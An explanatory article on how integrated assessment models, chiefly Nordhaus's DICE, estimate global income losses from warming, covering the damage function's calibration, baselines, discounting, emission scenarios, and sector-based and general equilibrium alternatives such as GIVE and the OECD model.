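# Projected global income losses from climate change in Nordhaus-style integrated assessment models

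## What a climate damage estimate measures

Since the 1970s, economists have estimated how much global warming will harm the world economy, usually as the percentage of world output or income per person lost at a given level of warming, such as 3°C. Many of these estimates come from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, emissions, the climate and the damage from warming in one set of equations. Others come from statistical studies of how past weather affected output, and modelers often build those results into the models. For roughly 3°C, published losses range from a few percent to more than half of income per person. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about how harmful warming is, but studies that agree about the harm can still report different percentages because they measure income, warming or time differently.

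The best-known of the models is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, published its first version in 1992. He won a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for bringing climate change into the study of long-run growth. He released the last version, DICE-2023, with Lint Barrage, and died on 30 October 2026 (Yohe 2026, *Remembering William D. Nordhaus*).

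### Once round the loop

DICE is a deliberately small model that treats the world as a single economy making a single good and advances in five-year steps. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) report in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* that a 500-year run of eleven scenarios takes twelve seconds on a good PC. In the model, economic activity causes warming, which in turn reduces economic output.

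Labor, capital and productivity determine the world's output, and producing it releases carbon dioxide, about 0.29 kg per dollar of output in 2020. That ratio falls by 1.5% a year at first, and climate policy cuts emissions further. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that the policies of 2023 cut emissions by 5%. Under those policies, output grows faster than the ratio falls, so carbon dioxide emissions rise from 43 billion tons in 2020 to 90 billion in 2100.

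Some of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air, and the rest goes into oceans, soils and plants. The share that stays depends on how much people have already emitted, because the oceans and land absorb a smaller share as they take up more carbon. About 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tons of carbon is still in the air after a century, compared with about 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tons. Older versions of DICE left out this effect. In the 2023 version, the carbon dioxide concentration under current policies rises from 416 parts per million in 2020 to 843 in 2100, about three times the pre-industrial level.

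Warming then depends on the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so each doubling adds the same amount. The eventual warming from one doubling is the climate sensitivity, which Barrage and Nordhaus set at 3.0°C, the center of the range given by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so it would eventually warm the Earth by about 4.8°C. Warming in the model reaches only 3.8°C in 2100, mainly because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm.

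The damage function then gives the share of world output lost at each level of warming. Barrage and Nordhaus call damages "the thorniest issue in climate-change economics". In their equation, warming of 3.8°C reduces output by 5.0%. People consume part of what is left and invest the rest, so a loss this year also means slightly less capital next year, and therefore slightly less output and slightly lower emissions. This feedback is weak, because an economy 5% smaller emits only about 5% less. The modelers set the paths of population and productivity in advance, and in DICE no amount of warming changes them.

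Users can run the model under given policies, or have the computer search for the emission cuts that make people best off over time, weighing the cost of cutting against the damage avoided. The result of that search depends heavily on the damage function. With the standard function, the best policy in DICE-2023 lets warming reach 2.7°C in 2100. When Barrage and Nordhaus use a function about three times as steep and change nothing else, the best policy limits warming in 2100 to 1.9°C.

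### The no-warming baseline

A headline that warming will cost "20% of income by 2100" almost always means that income in 2100 will be 20% below the no-warming baseline, the income the world would have without climate change, not 20% below today's income. Nearly every economist projects that this baseline will rise steeply.

If income per person grows by 2% a year without climate damage, the average person in 2100 will have 4.5 times the income of the average person in 2024 (1.02^76 ≈ 4.5). If climate damage lowers income in 2100 by 20%, that person will have 3.6 times the 2024 income instead. An economy with no climate damage would reach the same level in 2100 by growing 1.7% a year, or in late 2088 by growing 2% a year.

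| Loss in 2100 | Income per person in 2100, as a multiple of 2024 | Growth rate that gives the same result | Years behind the no-warming baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 2.0% | 0 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 1.9% | 3 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 1.7% | 11 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 1.1% | 35 |
| 78% | 1.0 | 0% | 76 |

It would take a loss of about 78% to leave the average person of 2100 no richer than the average person of 2024. Smaller losses can still be serious, because whole regions can get poorer while the global average rises. A 20% loss in every year from some date onward would also mean much less health, schooling and consumption, even for people who are better off than their grandparents.

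The baseline is also a guess about something nobody will ever observe, and the record of such guesses is poor. The 1992 version of DICE had world output growing 2.6-fold between 2015 and 2100, while the 2023 version has it growing 6.5-fold. Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of the model's output projections "a complete disaster". Its temperature projections did much better, with 1.17°C of warming by 2015 in the 1992 model against 1.15°C in the latest version. In DICE, damage is proportional to income, so an error in the growth forecast does not directly change the percentage lost at a given temperature. It does change the loss in dollars, and it also changes emissions and therefore warming.

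Barrage and Nordhaus use "baseline" to mean the world under current policies, including warming. This differs from the no-warming baseline against which they measure the loss.

### What counts as a loss

GDP measures what an economy produces for sale, along with government services. It leaves out much of what people value. Suppose a heat wave kills a thousand retired people in a country with an income of $1 trillion. GDP would barely change, and might rise slightly because of hospital spending. But if the country's citizens would pay $5 million to prevent one such death, the harm comes to $5 billion, and an economist would report a GDP-equivalent loss of 0.5%, meaning the deaths are as bad as a 0.5% cut in output. Similarly, when a flood destroys houses, GDP leaves out the lost wealth and rises with the rebuilding.

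DICE is intended to measure GDP-equivalent losses. Barrage and Nordhaus interpret consumption as "generalized consumption", which includes leisure, health and the services of nature as well as food and shelter. In practice, they include non-market harms where estimates exist and express the total loss as a share of ordinary market output. Most statistical studies instead use GDP or income as recorded in the national accounts. A 5% loss in DICE therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a 5% loss in a GDP study, and anyone comparing the two has to decide how to treat non-market harms such as deaths.

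A damage estimate also depends on the starting point from which warming is measured. DICE-2023 measures warming from 1765 and puts it at 1.43°C in 2025, a little higher than under the usual convention of starting in the late nineteenth century. A 3°C world in DICE is therefore about 1.6°C warmer than the present one. Statistical studies often measure from a recent climate, so 3°C of warming in those studies means about 4.4°C since pre-industrial times. If losses rise with the square of warming, as they do in DICE, the loss at 4.4°C is more than twice the loss at 3°C. A later starting point also leaves out the losses from warming that has already happened, which are about 0.7% of output a year under the DICE function.

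The 5.0% figure for 2100 is the loss in that year alone. A present-value loss adds up the damage of all years after reducing each future year's damage by a discount rate, on the reasoning that people prefer consumption sooner and that later generations will be richer. The discount rate in DICE-2023 averages 3.9% a year between 2020 and 2100, which makes a dollar of consumption in 2100 worth about five cents in 2020. At 2% it would be worth about twenty cents. Climate change can therefore look both large and small in the same model run. The best policy in DICE-2023 cuts the damage in 2100 from 5.0% of output to 2.6%, but it raises the present value of all consumption by only 1.7%, or $107 trillion, after subtracting the cost of cutting emissions.

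The social cost of carbon, the most widely used number from these models, depends on the same discounting. It is the present value, in dollars, of the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Barrage and Nordhaus put it at $61 for a ton emitted in 2020 under current policies. Their runs with fixed discount rates give values from $33 at 5% to $429 at 1%.

### Emission scenarios

DICE calculates its own emissions. Most statistical studies of damage take theirs from the shared scenarios that climate modelers use, and many of the largest published losses rest on one called SSP5-8.5. SSP5 is the fifth of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, in which the world grows rich by burning fossil fuels. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. In *Scenario-based actuarial climate risk assessment via calibration of the DICE model* (2025), which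 refits DICE to the five pathways, SSP5 emissions climb fast until around 2080. The predecessor of SSP5-8.5, RCP8.5, dates from 2011. According to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*, climate scientists meant RCP8.5 as a very high case, with nearly 5°C of warming by 2100. Many later users treated it as the expected future.

Few specialists would defend that reading now. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren et al., April 2026) sets out the scenarios that will feed the next IPCC assessment, and it drops SSP5-8.5. It concludes that emissions that high "have become implausible" (quoted in Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*), citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the introduction of climate policy and the recent course of emissions. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* describes that course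 as close to the old middle-of-the-road scenario. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which presents a fast substitute for full climate models, qualifies the judgment with an exception for a major reversal of policy.

The new top scenario reaches 3.3°C in 2100, compared with 4.7°C in the old one, according to Hausfather (2026) in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. The "medium" scenario, which resembles current policies, reaches 2.9°C. A separate report from the United Nations Environment Programme, published in October 2026, gives a similar figure of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if governments carry out their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

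These are central estimates, and the climate may respond more strongly than they assume. According to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new high scenario. Warming also continues after 2100, and Hausfather gives the medium scenario a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. The retirement of SSP5-8.5 therefore makes a very hot 2100 less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it is not evidence about how much damage a given amount of warming does.

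A loss projected for a particular year depends on how much warming the scenario assumes. A figure for 2100 under SSP5-8.5 describes a world nearly 2°C warmer than the one present policies point to, so the same study's loss at about 3°C is a more sensible figure to use. This adjustment also applies to DICE. Its current-policy run reaches 3.8°C in 2100, about a degree more than the two recent projections, because Barrage and Nordhaus assume that emissions grow by around 0.9% a year all century. At 2.8°C, their damage function gives a loss of 2.7% of output, a little over half the 5.0% they report for 2100.

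## The damage function in Nordhaus's DICE model

The 5.0% loss for 2100 and the 2.7% loss at 2.8°C come from the same short equation. DICE first calculates gross output, which is what the world would produce if warming did no harm, and then takes off a share for damage:

Net output = gross output × (1 − D)

D = 0.003467 × T²

D is the share of output lost, and T is global warming in °C since 1765. At 3°C, T² is 9, so D is 0.0312, or 3.1% of output. The full version of the first equation also subtracts the share of output spent on cutting emissions.

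| Warming since 1765 | Share of output lost | Extra loss from another 0.1°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.8% | 0.11 percentage points |
| 2°C | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 0.21 |
| 4°C | 5.5% | 0.28 |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 0.42 |

Barrage and Nordhaus settled on a loss of 3.12% of global output at 3°C of warming, then divided it by nine, the square of the temperature, to get the damage coefficient of 0.003467. The coefficient's four significant figures come from this division rather than from a measurement. That one point and the decision to square the temperature determine the rest of the curve.

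### Where the 3.12% comes from

The 3.12% is the sum of 1.62% from a survey of published studies, 1% for tipping points, and 0.5% that Barrage and Nordhaus added by judgment for harms the other two leave out.

The survey builds on a 2017 review by Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat. Barrage and Nordhaus say the same exercise for the previous version of DICE gave damages of 1.22% at 3°C. They raised this to 1.62% by adding newer studies, mostly from a 2021 survey by Franziska Piontek and colleagues. Richard Tol, an economist who has pooled much the same literature, points out that the Piontek survey doesn't use meta-analysis to reconcile its estimates, so Barrage and Nordhaus had to combine them into a single number themselves. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that the underlying studies generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest.

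The 1% for tipping points comes from one study, by Simon Dietz and three co-authors. The remaining 0.5% has to cover the missing harms, the uncertainty, and recent research that the survey doesn't reflect. These are good reasons to add something, but they would equally justify adding one or two percentage points. Adding two points instead of half a point would raise the loss at 3°C to 4.6%, and the loss at every other temperature by the same proportion.

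### What the equation assumes

Global temperature is the only climate variable in the equation. Nordhaus had already used it this way in 1991, as an index of the changes that tend to accompany it, such as those in rainfall and sea level. As a result, a world that reaches 2°C in 2050 loses the same 1.4% as one that reaches it in 2150, although the second has had another century to move its crops and build sea walls. A world that stays at 2°C for 300 years loses 1.4% every year, even though the sea keeps rising. If the temperature then fell to 1.5°C, the loss would drop to 0.8% at once, even though the melted ice would not have grown back. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that they omit the speed of warming and capture its duration only indirectly, if at all. The model therefore probably underestimates the damage from fast or prolonged warming.

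Because damage in DICE is proportional to income, 3°C of warming would do about $3.7 trillion of damage a year to the world economy of 2015 and $24 trillion to the one that the 2023 working paper projects for 2100. Damage as a share of income could fall as countries get richer, because they depend less on farming and can afford more protection. It could also rise, because people who already have plenty of goods may care more about losing things that goods can't replace, such as coral reefs. Dietz and Stern (2015), in *Endogenous growth, convexity of damage and climate risk*, mention a version of DICE by other economists that separates environmental quality from material goods so that their relative prices can change, which standard DICE can't do because it has only one good.

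DICE treats the world as a single economy, so a small global loss can include very large losses in some countries. If countries that produce 5% of the world's output lost a fifth of their own output, world output would fall by only 1%.

The curve is quadratic, so doubling the warming quadruples the loss. Barrage and Nordhaus cite literature reviews in support of this shape, but they fix the size of the loss only at 3°C, so the shape determines the loss at other temperatures. If the loss at 3°C is 3.12%, the quadratic curve gives a loss of 12.5% at 6°C. The loss would be 6.2% if it rose in proportion to warming, and 25% if it rose with the cube of warming. At 1.5°C the order reverses, and the cubic curve gives the smallest loss, 0.4%. The quadratic curve also has no temperature at which damage suddenly jumps, and Barrage and Nordhaus say that it doesn't reflect thresholds that might appear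 at 1.5°C or 2°C, beyond those in the tipping-point study.

Damage in DICE is a level effect, meaning that it lowers income without permanently slowing growth, because it affects later years only by reducing investment. With the model's production function and a constant saving rate, a permanent loss of 3.1% would slowly rise to about 4.4% as the capital stock shrank, and growth would then return to its old rate. Dietz and Stern regard lower investment as a weak channel compared with direct damage to capital or productivity. When they let warming cause such direct damage, steepened the damage curve at high temperatures and allowed for a high climate sensitivity, the model's recommended policy changed from modest emission cuts to strong ones.

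### The warning label

Barrage and Nordhaus attach a "warning label" to the damage function for large temperature increases. They calibrated it for warming between 1°C and 4°C, and the evidence above that range is very limited. They consider the range adequate because warming in their scenarios stays within it for the first hundred years. In the working paper, however, warming under current policies passes 4°C soon after 2100 and reaches 5.4°C in 2150, where the function gives a loss of about 10%. The social cost of carbon includes these later losses, reduced by discounting, even though they fall outside the calibrated range.

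At high levels of warming, the equation gives results that are hard to believe. It takes 12°C of warming to halve world output. In older versions of DICE it took about 18°C, which Dietz and Stern call "implausible". They also report that Nordhaus saw the curve above 3°C as a "placeholder". The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a steeper curve, in which 6°C of warming halves output.

The label means only that Barrage and Nordhaus think the studies they used can support an estimate at 3°C, not that the estimate is reliable.

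### How the estimate grew from 0.26% to 3.1%

Nordhaus's *To Slow or Not to Slow* (1991), the first economic analysis of how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions, began by sorting US national income by how much each activity depends on the weather. Farming, forestry and fishing, about 3% of income, were highly exposed. Another 10% or so, including construction, energy, water supply and hotels, was moderately exposed. Nordhaus expected a negligible effect on the remaining 87% or so, mostly manufacturing, trade, finance and government.

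Nordhaus then took estimates of the harm from doubling carbon dioxide, which he equated with 3°C of warming, largely from a 1988 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The table shows the items he quantified.

| Item | Gain or loss, billions of 1981 dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Farms, including the benefit of extra carbon dioxide to crops | −10.6 to +9.7 |
| More electricity, mainly for cooling | −1.65 |
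| Less fuel for heating | +1.16 |
| Land lost to the sea | −1.55 |
| Protecting sheltered coasts | −0.90 |
| Protecting open coasts | −2.84 |
| Central total | −6.23 |

The central total, which uses the midpoint estimate for farms (a loss of $0.45 billion), equals 0.26% of the national income of $2,415 billion. The cost of sea-level rise makes up 85% of the total. The total leaves out construction, forestry, water supply and hotels, whose effects are given only as a plus, a minus or a question mark. It also leaves out health, biodiversity and other things that people value but don't buy.

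Nordhaus knew the list was incomplete. He wrote that one might raise the figure to around 1% of world income to allow for the omissions, an adjustment he called "purely ad hoc". His "hunch" was that the full effect was unlikely to exceed 2%. To apply the result to the world, he assumed that the world economy of 2050 would have the same mix of industries as the United States of 1981. With a loss of 1% and a discount rate one percentage point above the growth rate, the harm from a ton of carbon came to $7.33, or about $2 per ton of carbon dioxide, and the best policy was to cut emissions by 11%.

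In *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change*, the economist Steve Keen (2020) objects that other economists assumed about 90% of GDP to be safe because it happens indoors. This fairly describes the 1991 arithmetic, in which 87% of the economy contributes no loss. Factories and offices also depend on roads, power lines, suppliers and healthy workers, all of which weather can damage. The objection has less force against DICE-2023, because its survey draws on many later studies that used several methods.

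Nordhaus started DICE from the same estimate. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999) trace the steps in *Climate Change Policy*. He rounded the American loss to 0.25%, raised it to 1% for what he hadn't counted, and raised it again to 1.33% because poorer countries depend more on farming and have less capacity to adapt. In the 1991 paper he had assumed for simplicity that damage was linear in the concentration of greenhouse gases. In DICE he made it quadratic in temperature, with a loss of 1.33% × (T/3)². The two increases therefore made up more than four-fifths of the first DICE damage estimate. In DICE-2023 the part based on judgment is about a sixth, or nearly half counting the separate addition for tipping points.

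Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, also interviewed 19 natural scientists, economists and other experts about the likely cost of warming, and found an "enormous" range of answers. He asked about 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090. Of the 18 who estimated economic losses, two put the loss from 3°C below 0.3% of world output and two put it above 15%. Roughgarden and Schneider report that the natural scientists were on average far more pessimistic than the mainstream economists, with environmental economists in between. Respondents who expected large losses also tended to place more of them outside the national accounts, so part of the disagreement was about harms that GDP doesn't record, such as the loss of species.

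Keen complains that such surveys diluted the scientists' warnings by averaging them with the economists' more optimistic answers. Averaging does hide this split, and some specialists in expert judgment advise against pooling groups that think so differently. But each group had only a few people, so Roughgarden and Schneider mostly pooled them anyway. It is also unclear whose answers deserve more weight, since the natural scientists knew more about what 6°C would do to the planet and the economists knew more about how economies adjust.

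The first version of DICE didn't use the survey, and its damage estimate was low even compared with other economists' estimates. Roughgarden and Schneider put four other published estimates from the early 1990s into the same quadratic form. The resulting formulas give losses at 3°C of 1.9% to 2.9%, compared with 1.33% in DICE. Using either of the two highest estimates in the model roughly doubled its recommended carbon tax.

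Nordhaus raised the figure over the following decades. Here are the losses that three versions of the model give:

| Version | Loss at 3°C | Loss at 6°C |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-1992 | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| DICE-2016 | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| DICE-2023 | 3.1% | 12.5% |

The latest increase in the damage coefficient is smaller than Barrage and Nordhaus suggest when they call the new coefficient "almost twice as large as in DICE-2016". Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, give the economists' predictions of the time as 2.1% at 3°C and 7.9% at 6°C, which are the losses in DICE-2016. The new loss at 3°C is only 1.5 times the old one. DICE-2016 used a slightly different formula, but that doesn't explain the gap. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, writes the share of output that survives as 1/(1 + aT + bT²).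 With a equal to zero and b just under 0.0024, this reproduces both of the old losses, and the new coefficient of 0.003467 is also about 1.5 times that value of b.

The likelier explanation is that Barrage and Nordhaus compared the new total with a re-estimate of the old one, rather than with the 2.1% that DICE-2016 used. They give 1.22% for the old survey and say they increased the judgmental adjustment to 0.5%, so the old adjustment must have been smaller. The old total would then be between 1.2% and 1.7%, and the new total of 3.12% is 1.8 to 2.6 times as much. Published results from the two models should differ by a factor of 1.5.

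### What the function implies inside the model

Barrage and Nordhaus published DICE-2023 in PNAS in March 2024. They kept the damage function from the April 2023 working paper but changed other parts of the model. For example, the carbon price under current policies now grows by 2.5% a year instead of 1%, and they rebuilt the discount rate to allow for the riskiness of climate investments. As a result, they now project 3.6°C of warming in 2100 under current policies, down from 3.8°C, and a loss of 4.4% of output in that year, down from 5.0%.

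Under the best policy in the published model, warming reaches 2.6°C in 2100, when damage reduces output by 2.3%. Emissions are 39% below their uncontrolled level in 2050 and 84% below it in 2100. The carbon price rises from about $6 a ton to $115 in 2050. Compared with current policies, this policy adds about $120 trillion to the present value of consumption, slightly less than one year of world output. The calculation assumes that every country takes part from 2025 with a single carbon price, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic.

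The best temperature in the model is 2.6°C because the damage curve is smooth. Around that temperature, another tenth of a degree costs about 0.18% of output a year, and this cost rises gradually with warming, with no jump at 2°C, the limit that governments adopted in the Paris Agreement. Keeping warming below 2°C is only slightly worse in the model, adding $107 trillion instead of $120 trillion, a difference of about 0.2% of the total value of consumption. A modest change in the damage function or in the assumed cost of clean energy could therefore move the best temperature a long way.

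The working paper's steeper damage function, under which the best policy limited warming to 1.9°C, has a loss of 9% at 3°C. Barrage and Nordhaus, who took the function from Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner's pooling of studies, have reservations about the sample and methods but regard it as a reasonable, more pessimistic reading of the literature. The 2°C limit passes the cost-benefit test with this function, and also with the standard function if the discount rate is 2%.

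The published social cost of carbon for a ton emitted in 2020 is $66 under current policies and $50 under the best policy. It is lower under the best policy because the damage function is quadratic, so each extra ton does less harm in a cooler world. With the 9% function, which is almost three times as steep, the value under the best policy is $124. That is only about two and a half times as high because the best policy then keeps the world cooler still. The social cost is higher for later tons, reaching $175 under current policies for a ton emitted in 2050.

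Earlier versions of DICE implied much weaker climate policy. Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the World Bank, told The Intercept that Nordhaus's projections were "wildly wrong", and singled out the idea that the world economy would do best at 3.5°C of warming. The model's optimal warming is now almost a degree lower, partly because its damage estimate is larger, but also because the 2023 version has a lower discount rate and lets policy reduce methane and other gases that earlier versions treated as fixed. The social cost of carbon for 2020 rose from $18 in a rerun of the 1992 model to $61 in the 2023 working paper, and Barrage and Nordhaus left it to later research to determine how much of that increase came from damages.

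## Adding up damages sector by sector

DICE represents all the harm from 3°C of warming with a single number. To find out which harms make up such a total, economists work from the bottom up. They estimate how much warming changes crop yields, deaths, energy bills, working hours and coastal flooding, put a monetary value on each change, and add up the results. Nordhaus did a rough version of this for the United States in 1991. Newer versions use far more data and cover the whole world, but the total still depends on which harms they include.

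### GIVE, a worked case

*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) presents the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE), a model that covers four kinds of harm. It estimates harm to crops for 16 regions and the other three kinds for each country.

A panel of health experts pooled published studies to estimate the percentage change in deaths from all causes per degree of global warming in each of ten regions. These estimates account for the lives saved by milder winters. For each country and year, GIVE calculates the extra deaths by multiplying the regional estimate by the amount of warming and the number of deaths expected without warming.

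Researchers estimated crop losses in two steps. They pooled studies of how heat, rainfall and extra carbon dioxide affect yields, then fed the yield changes into a model of world farm trade to estimate the loss after farmers and buyers adjust. They did this for 1°C, 2°C and 3°C of warming and joined the points with straight lines. GIVE also reduces the loss as a share of GDP when a country gets richer, because farming then makes up less of its economy. If income per person grows 4.5-fold, the loss as a share of GDP falls by about 37%.

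The energy calculation is simpler. Each degree of warming raises the cost of heating and cooling buildings by a fixed percentage of GDP, or lowers it where people save more on heating than they spend on extra cooling. For sea-level rise, the model splits the world's coast into more than 12,000 segments and picks the cheapest response for each, which may be to retreat, build defenses, or stay and accept the floods.

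To calculate a social cost of carbon from these sector damages, Rennert and colleagues run the model to 2300 twice, the second time with an extra 0.1 million tons of carbon in 2020. The difference in damage between the runs, discounted and divided by the number of tons, is the cost of one ton. They repeat this 10,000 times with different draws for economic growth, emissions, the climate and the damage. The average is $185 per ton of carbon dioxide.

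| Harm | Average cost per ton | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | $90 | $39 to $165 |
| Crops | $84 | −$23 to $263 |
| Energy for buildings | $9 | $4 to $15 |
| Sea-level rise | $2 | $0 to $4 |
| Total | $185 | $44 to $413 |

Deaths account for 49% of the total and crops for 45%. The range for crops runs below zero because in some draws the extra warmth and carbon dioxide help farmers more than they hurt them.

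The $2 for sea-level rise is surprisingly small, given that rising seas made up 85% of Nordhaus's 1991 total. The sea rises slowly, so most of the harm comes late and discounting shrinks it. In the model, every stretch of coast also adapts with foresight and at the lowest possible cost, which real coastal towns rarely manage. Rennert and colleagues accept that future work should separate plausible from optimal adaptation.

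The same coastal model can produce much larger numbers. de Bruin, Everett and Cassidy (2026), in *Developing data-driven damage and adaptation functions for Integrated Assessment Models*, use it to estimate flood damage in Africa in 2100 at 0.85% of GDP under a middling emissions scenario with 0.59 meters of sea-level rise, and at 13% under a very high one with 0.79 meters. The extra 20 centimeters seems unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference by itself, so I would put little weight on either figure alone.

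The $185 is more than four times the $44 that DICE-2016 gives. Rennert and colleagues changed the calculation in steps to explain the gap. A newer climate model, new growth and emissions projections and a 3% discount rate raised the figure from $44 to $59. Replacing the DICE damage function with the four sectors raised it to $80, and lowering the discount rate to 2% raised it to $185. The cut in the discount rate accounts for about three-quarters of the increase and the sectors for about 15%.

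Adding up damages by sector changes the shape of the damage curve, which is quadratic in DICE. In GIVE, extra deaths and energy costs both rise linearly with warming. Mortality is GIVE's largest sector, and its damages don't accelerate, although studies often find that heat deaths climb once the temperature passes a threshold. The crop estimates stop at 3°C, so crop damages above that are extrapolated.

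### The price of a death

Nearly half of the $185 depends on the price the model puts on a death. Economists call this price the value of a statistical life and infer it from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Rennert and colleagues start with a 1990 figure of $4.8 million from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Adjusting for inflation and income growth brings it to $10.05 million for an American in 2020. For other countries and later years they scale it by income:

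Value of a death = $10.05 million × (income per person ÷ US income per person in 2020)

A death in a country with a tenth of American income counts as about $1 million. The formula implicitly raises the income ratio to an exponent of 1, which is near the middle of the values that specialists recommend. The same death would count as $3.2 million with an exponent of 0.5 and $0.3 million with an exponent of 1.5, a tenfold difference.

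The formula also sets the price of a death at roughly 160 times annual income per person, in every country and every year, so one extra death a year for every 10,000 people costs about 1.6% of GDP. If 3°C of warming raised a country's death rate by 2%, from 8 to 8.16 per 1,000 people a year, the GDP-equivalent loss would be about 2.5%, not far below the total of 3.1% in DICE.

Many people find it repugnant to value a death in Chad at a small fraction of a death in Texas. The usual defense is that the figure measures how much of their own income people would give up for safety, and poor people have other urgent uses for their money. That is a reasonable way to decide how much a poor country should spend on its own road safety, but it seems much less reasonable when the danger comes largely from other people's emissions, because the victims' poverty then lowers the estimated damage from those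 emissions. Some economists respond with equity weights, which count a dollar lost by a poor person more heavily than a dollar lost by a rich one. GIVE has enough country detail to apply them, but the $185 estimate doesn't include them.

### FUND and PAGE

The US government's previous figure, $51 a ton, came from averaging DICE with two other models, FUND and PAGE. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) count all three among the field's foundational models. FUND, which Richard Tol developed in the 1990s, is the closest to GIVE in method. It covers more harms, including forestry, water supply, storms, several diseases and the loss of ecosystems, but the studies behind its equations are mostly decades old. It could show a net gain for the world from modest warming, because better harvests and lower heating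 bills come early, and it usually gave the lowest social cost of carbon of the three. GIVE still uses a parameter from Tol's work, the rate at which farming's share of the economy falls as income grows. PAGE, by Chris Hope at Cambridge, has only a few broad categories of damage, such as economic, non-economic and sea-level losses, plus the risk of a sudden large-scale change. It draws the steepness of each damage curve from a range. PAGE therefore represents uncertainty better than it explains it, since nobody can trace its non-economic losses to a particular disease or species.

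### Letting people trade, move and invest

Except for crops, GIVE counts each loss only in the country where it happens and leaves out the knock-on effects. A flooded factory, for example, raises costs for its customers abroad, and a farmer who loses a harvest may move to the city. General equilibrium models are designed to capture such links by finding the prices at which supply equals demand in all markets and regions at once.

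Chepeliev, van der Mensbrugghe and Vandyck (2026), in *Economy-wide and international spillovers of the economic impacts of climate change*, use crops to illustrate how economies adjust to climate damage. When yields fall, prices rise and people buy less. Farmers switch to crops that suffer less, and more of the world's supply comes from cooler countries. In their model of 27 regions and 30 industries, warming lowers world GDP by only 0.4–0.6% by 2050. Spillovers between countries make the world's welfare loss 1–6% larger than the sum of countries' domestic losses, so a loss of 0.50% would become at most 0.53%.

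The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has produced much larger estimates. A report using its earlier model put the loss at 0.7–2.5% of world GDP by 2060, with farming the largest part in most regions. Its 2026 model divides 186 countries into 927 regions. In *Measuring the macroeconomic cost of climate change from the ground up*, Baptista, Costa and Unsal describe how four hazards affect the economy. Heat makes workers less productive, floods destroy firms' capital, changing growing conditions reduce harvests, and rising seas take land from housing and production.

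| Loss of GDP per person | Current policies, 2050 | Current policies, 2100 | High emissions, 2050 | High emissions, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3% | 6.3% | 6% | 18% |
| OECD countries | 1.7% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 9% |

These losses are relative to a world whose climate stays as it was in the past. The current-policy scenario, SSP2-4.5, reaches about 2.7°C in 2100. DICE-2023 gives a loss of 2.5% at that temperature, including deaths, while the OECD figure of 6.3% leaves out the value of lives lost. The 18% comes from SSP5-8.5, which climate scientists have now dropped. The working paper, *The climate and adaptation spatial general equilibrium model (OECD‑CASGEM)*, reports "large associated uncertainty" for all of these numbers.

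Heat stress and weaker harvests contribute most to the losses in warm regions. Supply chains amplify the damage, because a firm that stops delivering holds up the firms that buy from it. Changes in trade patterns and the movement of workers lower the world's loss in 2100 under high emissions "by around 8%". If that means 8% of the loss, as the wording suggests, the loss without them would be about 19.6% instead of 18%. These changes also narrow the gap between regions, but they raise rents in places that receive workers and weaken demand in places that lose them.

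Cruz and Rossi-Hansberg (2024), in *The Economic Geography of Global Warming*, give people more ways to adapt. Their model covers the world at high spatial resolution, and local warming affects a place's productivity and how pleasant it is to live in. People can migrate, and firms can trade and innovate. Places that attract people also attract innovation, so migration today changes later growth. In the 2021 version, the average welfare loss was about 6%, according to *The economic geography of global warming* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. About half of that loss came from lower productivity, and the GDP loss was somewhat smaller than the welfare loss.

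The main result is how much the effects differ between regions. In that version, Cruz and Rossi-Hansberg found losses of up to 15% in parts of Africa and Latin America and gains in Siberia, Canada and Alaska. In the later version, they raised the worst losses to 20%. They are more confident about which places lose relative to others than about the global average. Migration accounts for much of the reduction in losses in the model, so the result depends on how many people can actually cross borders. Closing borders would keep more people in the places that lose most.

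In these models, trade and migration strongly affect who bears the loss, but they change the global total less than the estimates of direct harm do. The OECD projects a loss for 2050 at least five times as large as Chepeliev and colleagues do under a similar emissions path, though both models include trade. One reason may be that the OECD counts damage to firms' capital from river and coastal floods, which Chepeliev and colleagues leave out. The models may also assume that economies adjust too smoothly. Chepeliev and colleagues assume full employment, so a farm worker who loses a job to drought finds another one.

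### What the total can and can't show

The method's great advantage is that readers can trace each number to its source. Anyone who thinks $84 is too much for crops can replace the yield studies and run GIVE again. The US National Academies gave the difficulty of tracing results in this way as one reason not to base the social cost of carbon on statistical studies of GDP, according to *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2026).

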